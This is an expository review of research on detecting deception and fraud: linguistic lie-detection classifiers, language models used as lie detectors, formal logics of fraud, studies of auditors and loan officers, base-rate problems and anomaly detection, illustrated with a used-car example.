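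Other evidence supports the idea that lying takes extra effort. *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling?* (Burgoon, 2015) describes studies in which people took longer to lie than to tell the truth. It also cites a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies, in which eight of 13 regions were consistently more active during deceptive answers. These regions are associated with working memory, suppressing responses and switching between tasks.

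But Burgoon argues that whether lying is harder than telling the truth depends on the lie. Someone who skipped work to go gambling can answer "How was your day?" with "fine" as easily as anyone else. Leaving something out is easier than inventing a story. Telling the truth can even be harder than lying, as when a doctor has to tell a patient that he is dying. And in some experiments where cheating paid well and participants had little time to think, they produced selfish lies faster than honest answers. That finding is a problem for any theory in which liars always have to suppress the truth first.

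Bullshit is another difficult case for Walczyk's theory. Ana has never checked the brakes, so when Ben asks about them, she has no true answer about their condition to suppress. If lying is hard because the truth interferes, she should find it easier to say that the brakes are fine than to say that the gearbox is.

Walczyk and colleagues' theory suggests that Ben is more likely to notice signs of effort if he asks Ana something she hasn't prepared for, such as what the garage did to the gearbox and when. But an honest seller may also have to think hard about such a question, especially if she badly needs the money. Burgoon reports that high stakes can affect truthful people as much as liars, so Ben couldn't tell from a long pause whether Ana was honest.

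## Can a program detect deception from the words alone?

If Ana answers Ben's questions by email, he can't hear her pause and has only her words to judge by. Researchers who analyse language statistically try to judge from the text alone whether the writer is honest, without first working out what the writer believes or wants. They look for linguistic cues, which are measurable features that differ on average between honest and deceptive texts.

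Clark, Bello and Bringsjord listed language processing among the approaches speakers took at the 2015 symposium on deceptive machines. But none of the eleven paper titles in AAAI's volume mentions classifying texts, so someone may have given a talk on the approach without publishing a separate paper on it there. Most work on detecting deception from text comes from psychology and computational linguistics.

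### From texts to a verdict

Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 years of this research in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*. They describe a typical study in four steps:

1. Researchers collect texts and label each one honest or deceptive.
2. A program turns each text into numbers, called features. It may count single words or pairs of words, or count words by category, such as words for negative emotions. Newer programs use embeddings, long lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
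3. Another program, the classifier, learns from the labelled texts how to combine the features into a verdict.
4. The researchers test the classifier on texts it has not seen.

A simple classifier adds up the features after multiplying each by a weight:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Each x is a feature, each w is the weight the classifier has learned for it, and b is a constant. A positive score means "honest" and a negative one "deceptive". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier of hotel reviews has learned a weight of −0.5 for every "I" or "my" per 100 words and 0.8 for every word about space, such as "floor", and that b is zero. A review with eight first-person words and two spatial words scores −2.4, so the classifier labels it deceptive. A review with three first-person words and five spatial words scores 2.5 and is labelled honest.

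The fourth step is necessary because a classifier can do well on its training texts by learning their peculiarities. Researchers often use cross-validation, in which they divide a collection into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. This shows whether the classifier has memorised particular texts, but not whether it relies on a peculiarity of the whole collection.

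### Counting the words liars use

For *Lying Words*, Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues (2003) collected 568 texts from 287 students in five experiments. In three, students argued both for their real view on abortion and for the opposite view, on video, at a keyboard or by hand. In the fourth, students described people they liked and disliked, either honestly or as if their feelings were reversed. In the fifth, half the students took a dollar from a book, and then all the students told an interrogator that they had taken nothing.

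The researchers counted words with a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), whose dictionary sorted more than 2,000 words into 72 categories. They left out categories tied to a subject, such as death or religion, because they wanted cues that would work on any topic. Of the 29 they kept, they expected three kinds to matter:

- Liars would say "I" and "my" less, because they avoid owning their statements.
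- They would use more words for negative emotions, because they feel guilty.
- They would tell simpler stories, because inventing one takes effort. They would use fewer words that draw distinctions, such as "but", "except" and "without", and more plain verbs of motion, such as "walk" and "go".

All three predictions held on average. To test whether the cues carried over from one experiment to another, Newman and colleagues trained a classifier on four of the five experiments and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each experiment. The classifier was correct for 61 percent of texts overall and 67 percent when the topic was constant.

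This was a stricter test than cross-validation within one collection, but three of the five experiments were about abortion, so only the descriptions of friends and the denials of theft tested the classifier on a wholly new subject. The researchers also measured each count against the average for its own experiment. Ben has one email from one seller, so he would have no such average.

Later studies found different cues. In *On Lying and Being Lied To*, Hancock, Curry and colleagues (2008) analysed 242 transcripts of typed conversations. Liars again referred to themselves less, but they referred to others more, whereas Newman and colleagues had found that they did so less. Motivated liars avoided words about causes, while unmotivated ones tended to use more negations.

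Other cues are specific to one topic. Duran (2011), in *Uncovering the Hidden Cognitive Processes and Underlying Dynamics of Deception*, searched deceptive texts for phrases that were rare in comparable texts. People who misrepresented their views on abortion tended to argue in terms of formal law. Someone defending a view they don't hold might plausibly fall back on the law, but this cue wouldn't help detect lies about the condition of a used car.

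### Invented hotel reviews

*Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011) reported much higher accuracy. The researchers paid 400 online workers a dollar each to write a fake review of one of 20 popular Chicago hotels. Each worker received the hotel's name and website and had to imagine working in its marketing department, for a boss who wanted a glowing, realistic review. For comparison, the researchers took 400 five-star reviews of the same hotels from TripAdvisor. They left out reviews by first-time posters, which were more likely to be fake, and matched the two sets of reviews for length.

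Three students judged 160 of the reviews, and the researchers tested several classifiers on all 800.

| Who or what judged the reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three students | 53%, 57% and 62% |
| Classifier using parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs | 73.0% |
| Classifier using LIWC's categories | 76.8% |
| Classifier using single words | 88.4% |
| Classifier using single words and pairs of words | 89.6% |
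| Classifier using words, pairs and LIWC's categories | 89.8% |

All three students tended to believe the reviews, and one called fewer than 12 percent of them deceptive, although half were. The classifiers were tested on hotels that were absent from their training texts, so they couldn't succeed by learning which hotel had which problems.

Honest reviewers wrote more about the physical place, with words such as "bathroom", "floor", "small" and "location". Fake reviewers wrote about why they were travelling and with whom, using "vacation", "business" and "my husband". This makes sense if most of the workers had never seen the hotel. The fake reviews also resembled fiction in their grammar; for example, they used more pronouns.

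Two of the cues from *Lying Words* were reversed in the fake reviews. Fake reviewers used fewer negative words and more positive ones, as one would expect when the task is to praise a hotel. They also said "I" more often, perhaps to stress that they had been there. A classifier that had learned from the abortion essays to treat "I" as a sign of honesty would therefore have tended to mistake fake reviews for real ones.

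### Deception, or writing to order?

The hotel reviews also show how a classifier can score well without detecting deception. The two groups of texts may differ in something other than honesty, and the classifier cannot distinguish that difference from one caused by deception.

Ott and colleagues controlled the topic well. Their honest and fake reviews are all positive and cover the same hotels, so neither the hotel nor the praise distinguishes them. But the two groups of reviews came from different people writing under different conditions. Experienced TripAdvisor users wrote the honest reviews by choice, while online workers wrote all the fake ones to order, with the hotel's website in front of them and at most half an hour to finish. "Chicago" and "Hilton" were among the strongest signs of a fake. Liars may like to name the place they claim to have visited, or people who have just received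 a hotel's name and website may simply repeat words from them.

Ott and colleagues could have paid online workers who had stayed at the hotels to review them honestly. If the classifier also called those reviews deceptive, it would be detecting paid writing rather than deception. *Lying Words* mostly avoided this problem because in four of its five experiments each student wrote or spoke both honestly and deceptively.

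According to Loconte and colleagues, about a quarter of the 289 reports in their review used these hotel reviews, and the difference in where the two groups came from may have inflated the results. Another popular collection adds fake reviews by employees. This helps to separate deception from paid piecework, but employees know the hotel, so they may not leave the same cues as people unfamiliar with it.

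### Lies in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete to conquer a map by making alliances and breaking them. The players choose when to lie, and lying well helps them win. For *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) gathered 17,289 messages from experienced players. The sender of each message recorded whether it was meant to be truthful, and the receiver recorded whether it seemed truthful.

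With both labels, researchers can separate successful lies from failed ones and find honest messages that receivers wrongly doubted. The hotel reviews have only the first label, since nobody recorded whether each fake review fooled a traveller.

A model that used the context of the conversation and the balance of power between the players predicted lies nearly as well as human players did. This is a modest achievement, because people are generally poor at detecting lies. Knowing the balance of power could help because a promise of support may mean something different when it comes from a player who will soon be strong enough to attack. Masip and Herrero's *New Approaches in Deception Detection I* (2015) describes a similar change in psychology, where some researchers have given up on behavioural cues and look for evidence in the situation.

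*Should I Trust You?* (2025) also looks for deception in Diplomacy negotiations, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. It starts from the observation that good players, unlike typical ones, can recognise when an offer sounds too good to be true. Doing so requires some idea of what the other player stands to gain, which word counts don't provide.

### What the label stands for

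A classifier learns whatever distinction its training labels mark, and that distinction varies between collections. In the hotel reviews, "deceptive" means invented. A worker who wrote "we stayed here for our anniversary" was stating something she believed false. But if she had never seen the rooms, she may have had no opinion about whether they were beautiful, and calling them beautiful would then be bullshit in BIC, the logic of Sakama and colleagues. The rooms may also have been beautiful. Each review has a single label, which doesn't separate these cases.

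Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, describe a widely used collection of courtroom transcripts in which the labels depend on the evidence and the verdict. These labels record whether a claim was false, as far as the court could tell, so a witness who was honestly mistaken could be labelled as lying.

In their own collections, Velutharambath and colleagues label a text deceptive only if the writer argues for something contrary to their own belief, whether or not it is true. This criterion follows the traditional definition of lying.

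| Collection | What "deceptive" means | Closest category in the logics |
|---|---|---|
| Newman and colleagues' abortion texts | Presenting a view one rejects as one's own | A lie about what one believes |
| Ott and colleagues' hotel reviews | Inventing a stay | Lies about the stay, often bullshit about the hotel |
| Courtroom transcripts | Contradicted by the evidence or verdict | A false claim, which may be sincere |
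| Peskov and colleagues' Diplomacy messages | Untruthful according to the sender | A lie |
| Velutharambath and colleagues' arguments | Contrary to the writer's belief | A lie |

None of these collections has a label for paltering. Ana's email about the wheels would be labeled "honest" in the last one, because she believes every word. The Diplomacy players might have marked some true but misleading messages as untruthful, depending on how each player understood the question. If a player kept quiet about an attack, there would be no message to label.

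Loconte and colleagues found that 64 percent of the reports dealt with fabrication, and they call for work on omissions and on lies embedded in mostly true accounts. To study paltering, researchers could ask people to mislead a reader using only true statements, and record both the text and the false conclusion each writer intended.

### Arguments the writer doesn't believe

Velutharambath and colleagues built three collections of belief-based texts, called DeFaBel, on questions such as whether camels store water in their humps. In the first, German speakers wrote an argument for an assigned statement and then reported whether they believed it. But arguing for a claim can change a person's mind, so the belief people report afterwards may not be the one they had while writing.

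The researchers therefore changed the procedure for a second German collection and an English one. Each participant saw ten statements, picked the one they believed most strongly, confirmed the choice and explained it. They then wrote one argument for the statement and one for its opposite, in random order. To raise the stakes, the researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and said the texts would appear in a public forum. The three collections contain 1,031, 968 and 804 texts.

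No linguistic cue correlated significantly with deception in any of them. The researchers ran the same analysis on four older English collections, where some cues correlated with deception, but only weakly and not always in the same direction. For example, LIWC has a measure of how "authentic" a text sounds. Honest texts scored higher on it in two collections of opinions, while deceptive texts scored higher in a collection of single sentences on any subject and in one about people's plans for the week.

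A real cue can be too weak to reach significance. With 804 texts and, say, 100 features, a correlation has to exceed about 0.12 to pass the kind of correction that Velutharambath and colleagues applied. In the collection of single sentences, which contains 7,168 texts, a correlation of about 0.04 would pass. The researchers note that its correlations were about as weak as DeFaBel's, and its size alone could explain why some of them were significant. But a cue with a correlation of 0.12 would by itself sort only about 55 percent of texts correctly, so missing a few such cues matters little in practice.

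The classifiers can combine many weak cues, and their results also support the negative result. Velutharambath and colleagues tested them on topics absent from the training texts and report F1 scores, which account for both missed lies and false alarms. Random guessing scores about 0.5. On one of the opinion collections, classifiers using word counts and other features scored between 0.7 and 0.8, and BERT, a neural network the researchers trained further for this task, came close to 0.8. On DeFaBel, all the classifiers scored close to chance or below it.

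Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that classifiers succeed on other collections by exploiting patterns that come from how the texts were collected. Another possible explanation is the subject matter. The opinion collections deal with abortion, euthanasia and similar subjects, and people may well write differently when they argue against a moral conviction than when they argue that camels store water. In one of these collections, honest writers used "I" more and deceptive writers were more negative. *Lying Words* found both cues in students arguing about abortion. The cues might therefore be real but limited to subjects people care about.

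The task may also have hidden any cues. Participants were told to persuade, and honest and dishonest writers can both follow the conventions of persuasive writing. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that a liar and a debater may be indistinguishable in such texts. The participants arguably were debaters, since they argued for a position because someone had asked them to. If so, they may not have been lying, and the texts would have contained little deception to find.

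### Asking a language model

Large language models can judge a text without any training examples. Velutharambath and colleagues asked several, including GPT-4o-mini and two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, whether the writer of each text was being deceptive. They told the models that writers can hold false beliefs, so intention mattered more than factual accuracy.

Given this simple request, the models labeled most texts honest. They were often right when they labeled a text deceptive, but they missed most of the deceptive texts. The three students who read hotel reviews had the same bias. It may be reasonable in ordinary life, as Street argues about people, but about half of these texts were deceptive.

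The reasons Mistral gave suggest that it was judging whether the claims were correct, rather than whether the writers believed them. Two writers argued that camels store water in their humps, one who believed it and one who did not. Mistral called both arguments truthful and described the false claim as a fact each time. Another writer believed that the humps hold water but argued, correctly, that they hold fat, much as Sartre's prisoner lied about the cemetery and happened to be right. Mistral answered that this author was "providing correct information", which was true but did not answer the researchers' question. The text alone gives no hint of what its author believes about camels, so it is hard to see how Mistral could have answered better.

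Changing the prompt affected the models' bias toward one answer more than their accuracy. When the smaller models were told to reason step by step before answering, they called more texts deceptive, including honest ones. The best scores on DeFaBel were between 0.53 and 0.57, apart from one of 0.73 that came from calling everything deceptive. GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not do substantially better than the smaller models.

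On two of the older collections, GPT-4o-mini and Llama did better when the researchers gave them labelled texts similar to the one in question, scoring at least 0.75. But this method requires labelled texts of the same kind, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models would do in a new situation.

Results on other material vary just as much. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes a study in which AI lie detection was only slightly more accurate than chance for hotel reviews and opinions about friends, but nearly 80 percent accurate for real trials. Lies in court may be easier to detect because the stakes are high. But a guilty defendant and an honest witness also have different things to talk about, and a language model's training data may include coverage of a public trial.

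### A ceiling of about 75 percent

Loconte and colleagues combined the results of 3,653 classifiers on 97 collections of texts. Average accuracy was 74.4 percent on collections in which half the texts were deceptive. Lies are usually rarer outside the laboratory, which makes them harder to detect. According to the research that Masip and Herrero summarise, people classify about 54 percent of messages correctly, and police officers and judges do no better than anyone else.

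Trained coders who score statements by hand for qualities such as sensory detail reach about 70 percent accuracy. Loconte and colleagues conclude that no method of detecting deception from words alone can exceed 70 to 75 percent.

More advanced programs have barely improved accuracy. Compared with simple statistical classifiers, networks like BERT were 3.5 percentage points more accurate and large language models were 1.2 points less accurate. Most of the large language models were given a prompt but no further training for the task. The search for studies ended in March 2025, so the comparison leaves out later models. We don't know whether today's models do better, but even a more capable model can't recover a writer's belief from a text that doesn't reveal it.

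Accuracy also falls on new material. Testing a classifier on a collection it had not learned from lowered its predicted accuracy from about 81 to 76 percent. This may understate the difficulty, because a different collection can still contain the same kind of text, such as more hotel reviews. Some classifiers dropped to chance on other kinds of text, including one that had learned to detect deceptive opinions and was tested on deceptive statements about people's intentions. Only 24 percent of the classifiers in the review were tested on independent data.

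These comparisons come from a statistical model that fits at least one part of the data poorly. It predicts an accuracy of only 12.8 percent for collections with the least reliable labels, such as those based on other people's impressions. That is implausible, because reversing the verdicts of such a classifier would make them right 87 percent of the time. Loconte and colleagues warn that this figure mixes the effect of poor labels with that of the online sources they come from. The smaller differences between methods also deserve some caution.

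In this review, Loconte and colleagues consider classifiers the best method available and hope for a general model of deception trained on all the existing collections. Velutharambath and colleagues, who ran the DeFaBel experiments, doubt that text carries a reliable signal, at least when little is at stake. They disagree mainly about what classifiers have learned. Averaging over thousands of classifiers makes the accuracy figure more precise, but it doesn't correct for a flaw if many of the collections share it. Only 12 percent of the reports used tasks in which the researchers could verify each statement, such as describing a video. A general model trained on data from the rest might learn many patterns that come from how researchers collected the lies.

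### What a classifier doesn't represent

Classifiers have one clear advantage over the models of belief and intention, in that they work on real texts by thousands of people and nobody has to write down in advance what each person believes. Isaac and Bridewell's framework, FIDE, can represent Ana's ulterior motive, but it has no finished program to find it.

However, a classifier labels the text as a whole, so if Ana's email contains nine true sentences and a lie about the gearbox, Ben doesn't learn which sentence to doubt. He also doesn't learn whether she is lying or bullshitting, so he doesn't know whether to press her or ask a mechanic. The classifier doesn't represent what she believes, what she wants him to think, or what he already knows.

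Suppose Ana palters by writing that a garage in the next town checked all four wheels on 3 March and found them in excellent order. Psychologists who study deceptive language expect honest statements to contain more checkable names, places and dates, because liars avoid them. Ana's sentence contains such details, so a classifier that had learned this cue would rate it as more likely to be honest.

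Some classifiers come close to the reasoning Ben needs. Ott and colleagues used one that compares how probable a review's words would be if it were honest with how probable they would be if it were fake. Ben also compared probabilities when he worked out that praise for the wheels made a faulty gearbox more likely, but his were about what different sellers would choose to mention. To learn those from examples, a classifier would need emails from many sellers, with a record of what each seller knew about the gearbox and wanted the buyer to think.

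## What more does fraud involve, and can a machine detect it?

Fraud is deception that breaks a rule or a duty, usually for gain. It often relies on documents and helpers. Suppose Ana writes in the car's service book that a garage overhauled the gearbox in March, and adds a forged stamp. No garage has worked on the gearbox. If Ben buys the car because of the entry, she has deceived him for money and broken a rule against falsifying service records.

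A forged document can succeed where a spoken lie would fail. In van Ditmarsch's logic of announcements, Ana's claim convinces Ben only if he thinks she knows the state of the gearbox. The stamp makes the claim seem to come from a mechanic, so it can work even if Ben thinks Ana knows nothing about cars. A document also lasts, so when Ben sells the car, the entry may deceive a buyer Ana has never met. BIC can't easily represent that buyer, because its communication operator always specifies a particular hearer.

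Traders also use documents to protect themselves. *A Formal Analysis of Auditing Principles for Electronic Trade Procedures* (Bons, Dignum and colleagues, 2000) studies procedures in which partners who have no reason to trust each other exchange documents to verify that each has kept its side of the agreement. Who issues a document matters. If the garage sent its records straight to Ben, Ana would have no chance to alter them.

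### Deception that breaks a rule

*Towards a Generic Fraud Ontology*, which aims to give fraud-detection software a common vocabulary, quotes a definition agreed by members of the European Healthcare Fraud and Corruption Network. Under this definition, civil fraud can consist of false, incorrect or incomplete statements or documents, or of silence that breaks a legally enforceable duty to disclose. These count as fraud only if, as a result, someone misappropriates, wrongfully keeps or misuses other people's money or property.

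The definition omits most of the conditions that the logicians include. It doesn't mention anyone's beliefs or intentions, so, read literally, it could cover a patient who fills in a claim form wrongly by accident. It also doesn't require a victim who believes anything. If a computer pays a false claim that no person reads, the money is lost even though nobody has acquired a false belief. But the definition does include the duty to disclose, which Sakama and colleagues admitted that BIC can't express.

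*Formal Definitions of Fraud* (Firozabadi, Tan and Lee, 1999) combines belief, action and obligation in a logic. Such logics usually have an action operator E, where E_a p means "Ana brings it about that p", and an obligation operator O, where O p means "it is obligatory that p".

To apply these operators to the service book, let s stand for "a garage overhauled the gearbox in March" and d for "the book contains an entry for work that nobody did". One can then write Ana's fraud as

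B_a ¬s ∧ E_a d ∧ O ¬E_a d ∧ E_a B_b s

She believes that no garage overhauled the gearbox. She makes the false entry, which she is obliged not to make, and causes Ben to believe it. Removing any part of the formula changes the verdict.

| What happens instead | Part that no longer holds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ana copies a garage's bill into the book without noticing that it is for another car | B_a ¬s | An honest mistake, though she has still broken the rule |
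| No rule covers notes that owners write themselves | O ¬E_a d | Deception without fraud |
| Ben telephones the garage before he believes the entry | E_a B_b s | An attempt at fraud |

The formula doesn't say that Ben believes Ana *because of* the entry. If he never opened the book and believed her because she also told him about the overhaul, all four parts would still be true, even though the forgery had no effect. Sakama and colleagues' causal arrow, which they sketched as an extension of BIC, could connect the entry to Ben's belief. The formula also omits Ana's profit, which would need a further part.

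The same operators can describe a guilty silence. If f means "the gearbox is faulty", a seller who breaks a duty to disclose satisfies

B_a f ∧ O E_a B_b f ∧ ¬E_a B_b f

Unlike BIC's definition of withholding, this formula excludes the householder facing a burglar, who has no obligation to say where the valuables are.

Both formulas assume that someone has already written down the obligations. But according to Buell's *Novel Criminal Fraud*, fraud law adapts to new commercial practices, and courts and enforcers often decide whether a new practice was fraud by examining afterwards whether the person was conscious of doing wrong. In the notation above, they look for B_a O ¬E_a d, Ana's belief that she was obliged not to do it. This is awkward for a program because her belief about the rule helps determine whether the rule existed.

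### Can an accomplice decide to be innocent?

Suppose the stamp is real. Ana's cousin works at the garage and stamps the false entry for £50, knowing what she will do with it. He tells himself that he only wants the £50 and that what Ben believes is Ana's business. If an accomplice is guilty only when he intends the deception, perhaps the cousin can avoid guilt by taking care not to intend it.

Selmer Bringsjord and Alexander Bringsjord raised this problem at the 2015 symposium on deceptive machines, in *Can Accomplices to Fraud Will Themselves to Innocence, and Thereby Dodge Counter-Fraud Machines?* The paper is only three pages long, according to dblp, which leaves little room for a formal system or a working program.

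In BIC, the cousin's manoeuvre could succeed, because agents needn't intend everything they expect to happen. He can stamp the book believing that this will deceive Ben, without intending to deceive him.

If knowledge were enough for guilt, the cousin would be guilty, but so might a shopkeeper who sells Ana an ink pad after hearing her boast about her plans. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether an accomplice must want the crime to happen or need only know that he is helping.

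Another answer comes from the doctrine of double effect, an old ethical principle that sometimes permits an act with a harmful side effect that the agent foresees but doesn't intend. The publication list of Bringsjord's laboratory, the RAIR Lab (2022), includes a 2017 paper with Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu on automating the doctrine. The cousin's excuse is a crude version of it, but not intending the harm would satisfy only one of the doctrine's conditions. The act also has to be permissible apart from its effects, and stamping a false record isn't. The good effect has to outweigh the harm too, and £50 for the cousin doesn't outweigh a ruined purchase for Ben.

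Changing his intentions might not help him against a machine. A fraud-detection program would have to infer his intentions from records of the entry, the stamp and the payment, and these would stay the same if only his private attitude changed. If he truly didn't intend the deception, the program might be wrong about his intentions, but it would still be right about what he knew and did.

### An agent that takes the examiners' exam

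Joe Johnson's paper for the same symposium, *Toward an Intelligent Agent for Fraud Detection*, was more practical. Johnson set out to build an agent that could pass the exam fraud investigators take to become Certified Fraud Examiners. This follows psychometric AI, in which researchers develop programs to pass established tests.

Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Intelligent Agent Development Using Unstructured Text Corpora and Multiple Choice Questions* (2016), describes four versions of the agent. The main source of knowledge for the first three was the *Fraud Examiners Manual*.

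1. The first relied on shallow features of the exam's text and the overall structure of the manual. A program of this sort might, for example, exploit how often "all of the above" is the right answer.
2. The second used the manual's table of contents and other features to divide it into smaller documents, and searched these for the answer.
3. The third used machine learning to find the exact paragraphs relevant to each question.
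4. The fourth represented the meaning of one kind of fraud, doctor shopping, in the deontic cognitive event calculus, a version of the cognitive event calculus that includes obligations.

Doctor shopping means visiting several doctors to collect prescriptions for the same drug. A patient might get a Vicodin prescription from one doctor on Monday and ask another for one on Tuesday without mentioning the first. To explain why this is fraud, a program needs to represent what the second doctor believes, what the patient knows and what he has a duty to tell her. The calculus can express all of these, as well as whether he already had the first prescription when he asked for the second.

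The first three versions need none of this. A program can find the paragraph that defines doctor shopping and choose the matching answer without representing a patient or a doctor, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent reasons like an examiner. The fourth version comes much closer, but it covers only one scheme, and someone had to write its knowledge as formulas.

Exam candidates also know from the question what to think about. In practice, a fraud examiner often begins with accounts that look normal and has to work out that there is something to investigate.

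### Accounts designed to mislead

A company can falsify its accounts by changing a single number. Suppose it starts the year with goods worth $4 million, buys another $10 million worth, and has $5 million worth left at the end. The goods it sold cost $9 million. If it sold them for $12 million, it made $3 million before other expenses. If the managers value the leftover goods at $6 million, the reported cost of the goods sold falls to $8 million and the reported profit rises to $4 million, although sales have not changed.

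In *Errors in Detecting Financial Deception*, Grazioli (1998) tested whether bankers would notice such manipulations. Eighteen loan officers at a large American bank, with an average of 15 years in finance, each assessed the risk of lending $5 million to a company. The cases drew on real filings, newspaper articles and bank manuals. The officers didn't know that the companies had deliberately made themselves look more profitable, by methods ranging from overvaluing their inventory to inventing assets.

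Only four of the 18 recognised that the information was misleading. Six judged the company a sound borrower. The other eight also missed the deception, but they concluded that the company was in some financial difficulty and lowered its rating, which would have given the bank some protection.

The officers thought aloud as they worked, and Grazioli compared their reasoning with that of a computer model. The model is a set of "if … then" rules that detects the manipulations in these cases. It works in four steps:

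1. It notices a figure that violates its expectations, such as inventory that grows while sales stay flat.
2. It looks for explanations, including the possibility that the managers manipulated the figure.
3. It evaluates each explanation.
4. It combines the results into an overall assessment.

| Where the officers went wrong | Errors | Opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or dismissing a manipulated figure | 24 | 48 |
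| Noticing the figure but not suspecting manipulation | 15 | 24 |
| Failing to confirm a correct suspicion | 0 | 24 |
| Leaving their own suspicions out of the final assessment | 8 | 24 |

At the second step, some officers accepted the figure as an accurate description of the company. Others took it as a symptom of real trouble, such as weak demand. Officers who detected the deception made this kind of error at 18 percent of their opportunities, compared with 91 percent for those who didn't. The two groups didn't differ significantly in their other errors. Grazioli concludes that the key to detecting deception is to consider it as a possible explanation.

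This conclusion is partly true by definition, because nobody can report that accounts are misleading without first suspecting it. More interestingly, the successful officers weren't significantly better at noticing odd figures. But only four officers succeeded, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. It also included no honest companies, so an officer who accused every applicant would have got a perfect score.

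In *Detecting Deception* (2001), Paul Johnson, Grazioli and colleagues gave a harder task to more senior people, asking 24 partners in international accounting firms to review four cases about real companies that had committed financial fraud. Many of the auditors failed to detect the manipulations, but a few succeeded consistently.

An auditor rarely meets a fraud at work, so professional experience doesn't easily explain this success. Johnson and his colleagues propose that the successful auditors used strategies they had learned from deception in everyday life. When these auditors found an inconsistency, they interpreted it by considering what the managers wanted and what the managers could have done to get it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals.

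For example, an auditor might ask why a company would overvalue its unsold goods. If the managers are applying for a loan, they have a motive, because they want to look profitable, and a means, because they control how the company values its inventory. Bridewell and Isaac's emergency doctor reasons in much the same way, but Johnson and his colleagues ran their version as a program, which detected the frauds in all four cases.

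The researchers think the auditors failed because they lacked some of the accounting knowledge needed to apply these strategies. An auditor may know that managers sometimes cheat, but not see how a particular entry would help them cheat. To test this explanation, the researchers introduced faults into the program to match the errors each auditor had made. The resulting models accounted for 84 of the 96 results, or 88 percent. This gives the explanation only limited support, because the researchers chose the faults using the auditors' errors in these same cases. A stronger test would be to predict each auditor's result on a fifth case.

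*The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations* provides better evidence that the strategy itself helps. In an experiment, auditors prompted to link warning signs to the goals of the client's managers identified more of the relevant fraud risks than auditors who received no prompt. The idea of applying Dennett's stance to auditing goes back to *Fraud detection* (Johnson, Grazioli and Jamal, 1993).

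Software could give a similar prompt. Grazioli suggests that the bank's system could highlight figures that are both unexpected and useful to the managers, and propose manipulation as one explanation. The system the loan officers used did neither.

### Why most alarms are false

A prompt to think of fraud will also make people suspect honest companies, and there are usually many more of those. Suppose that 1 percent of cases are fraudulent, and that a detector gives the right answer for 90 percent of the fraudulent cases and 90 percent of the honest ones. Of 10,000 cases, 100 are fraudulent, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 honest cases. The probability that an alarm is true is therefore

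90 / (90 + 990) ≈ 0.083

or about 8 percent. The result depends heavily on how common fraud is.

| Share of cases that are fraudulent | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

Laboratory studies often use equal numbers of honest and deceptive cases, as in the first row. *Advancing the assessment of automated deception detection systems* criticises papers that introduce new detectors without considering how rare deception is or the consequences of errors. This makes the detectors seem more accurate and useful than they are where few people have malicious intent. The same problem affects text classifiers, such as the one in *A computational model for financial reporting fraud detection*, which distinguished fraudulent company filings from honest ones by the language managers used to discuss their results. If 1 percent of cases were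 fraudulent and a text classifier were right 74 percent of the time on both fraudulent and honest cases, fewer than 3 percent of the cases it flagged would be fraudulent.

Accuracy alone can hide this. A program that never raised an alarm would be right in 99 percent of these cases and catch no fraud. Bhargava, Zhong and Lu (2002), in *Fraud Formalization and Detection*, describe two more useful measures, the share of alarms that are true and the share of frauds that the detector finds. In the example, 8 percent of the alarms are true, and the detector finds 90 percent of the frauds.

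Clearing more honest cases correctly would improve the reliability of the detector's alarms far more than catching the last few frauds would. If the detector caught all 100 frauds but still flagged 990 honest cases, about 9 percent of its alarms would be true. If it still caught only 90 frauds but correctly cleared 99 percent of the honest cases, it would raise 99 false alarms, and 48 percent of its alarms would be true.

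A detector can be worth using even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose each investigation costs £500 and always reveals whether there was a fraud. Investigating all 1,080 alarms costs £540,000, or £6,000 for each fraud found. This pays if the average fraud costs more than £6,000, leaving aside the harm to honest people who come under suspicion.

Some commercial systems ignore any fraud that would cost less than investigating it. As Bhargava and colleagues point out, this works badly when small frauds are frequent, because the losses add up. A fraudster who knows the limit can also stay below it, for example by stealing £400 a hundred times.

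### Unusual records

Statistical anomaly detection looks for records that differ from the normal pattern. A simple method subtracts the average from a new value and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how much the values usually vary. If a garage's invoices average £400 with a standard deviation of £100, an invoice for £900 is five standard deviations above the average, so the program flags it. More complex methods compare many features at once.

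*Know Your Enemy*, a presentation from the Institute of Internal Auditors, describes how auditors can combine this method with newer AI. Rules and machine learning scan all of an organisation's transactions and flag suppliers that may not exist, duplicates, and payments that someone may have split to stay under an approval limit. An AI agent then gathers evidence about each alert from several sources and writes a memo, but a human auditor makes the final decision. The presentation doesn't measure how many frauds such a system catches or how many of its alerts are false.

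An anomaly score doesn't represent what anyone believes or intends. The £900 invoice could be a fraud, a typing error or an expensive repair, and the score would be the same. Whoever wrote a rule about split payments had thought about why an employee might want two payments of £4,900 instead of one of £9,800, but the program only checks the amounts. It won't recognise a different trick that serves the same purpose.

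Anomaly detection works better against some frauds than others. Bhargava and colleagues distinguish impersonators, who take over other people's accounts, from swindlers, who are legitimate users and cheat by deception. An impersonator is likely to spend differently from the account's owner, which a program can detect. A swindler uses his own account and may behave normally until he cheats. Bhargava and colleagues wrote that swindlers were harder to detect and that earlier research had concentrated on impersonators.

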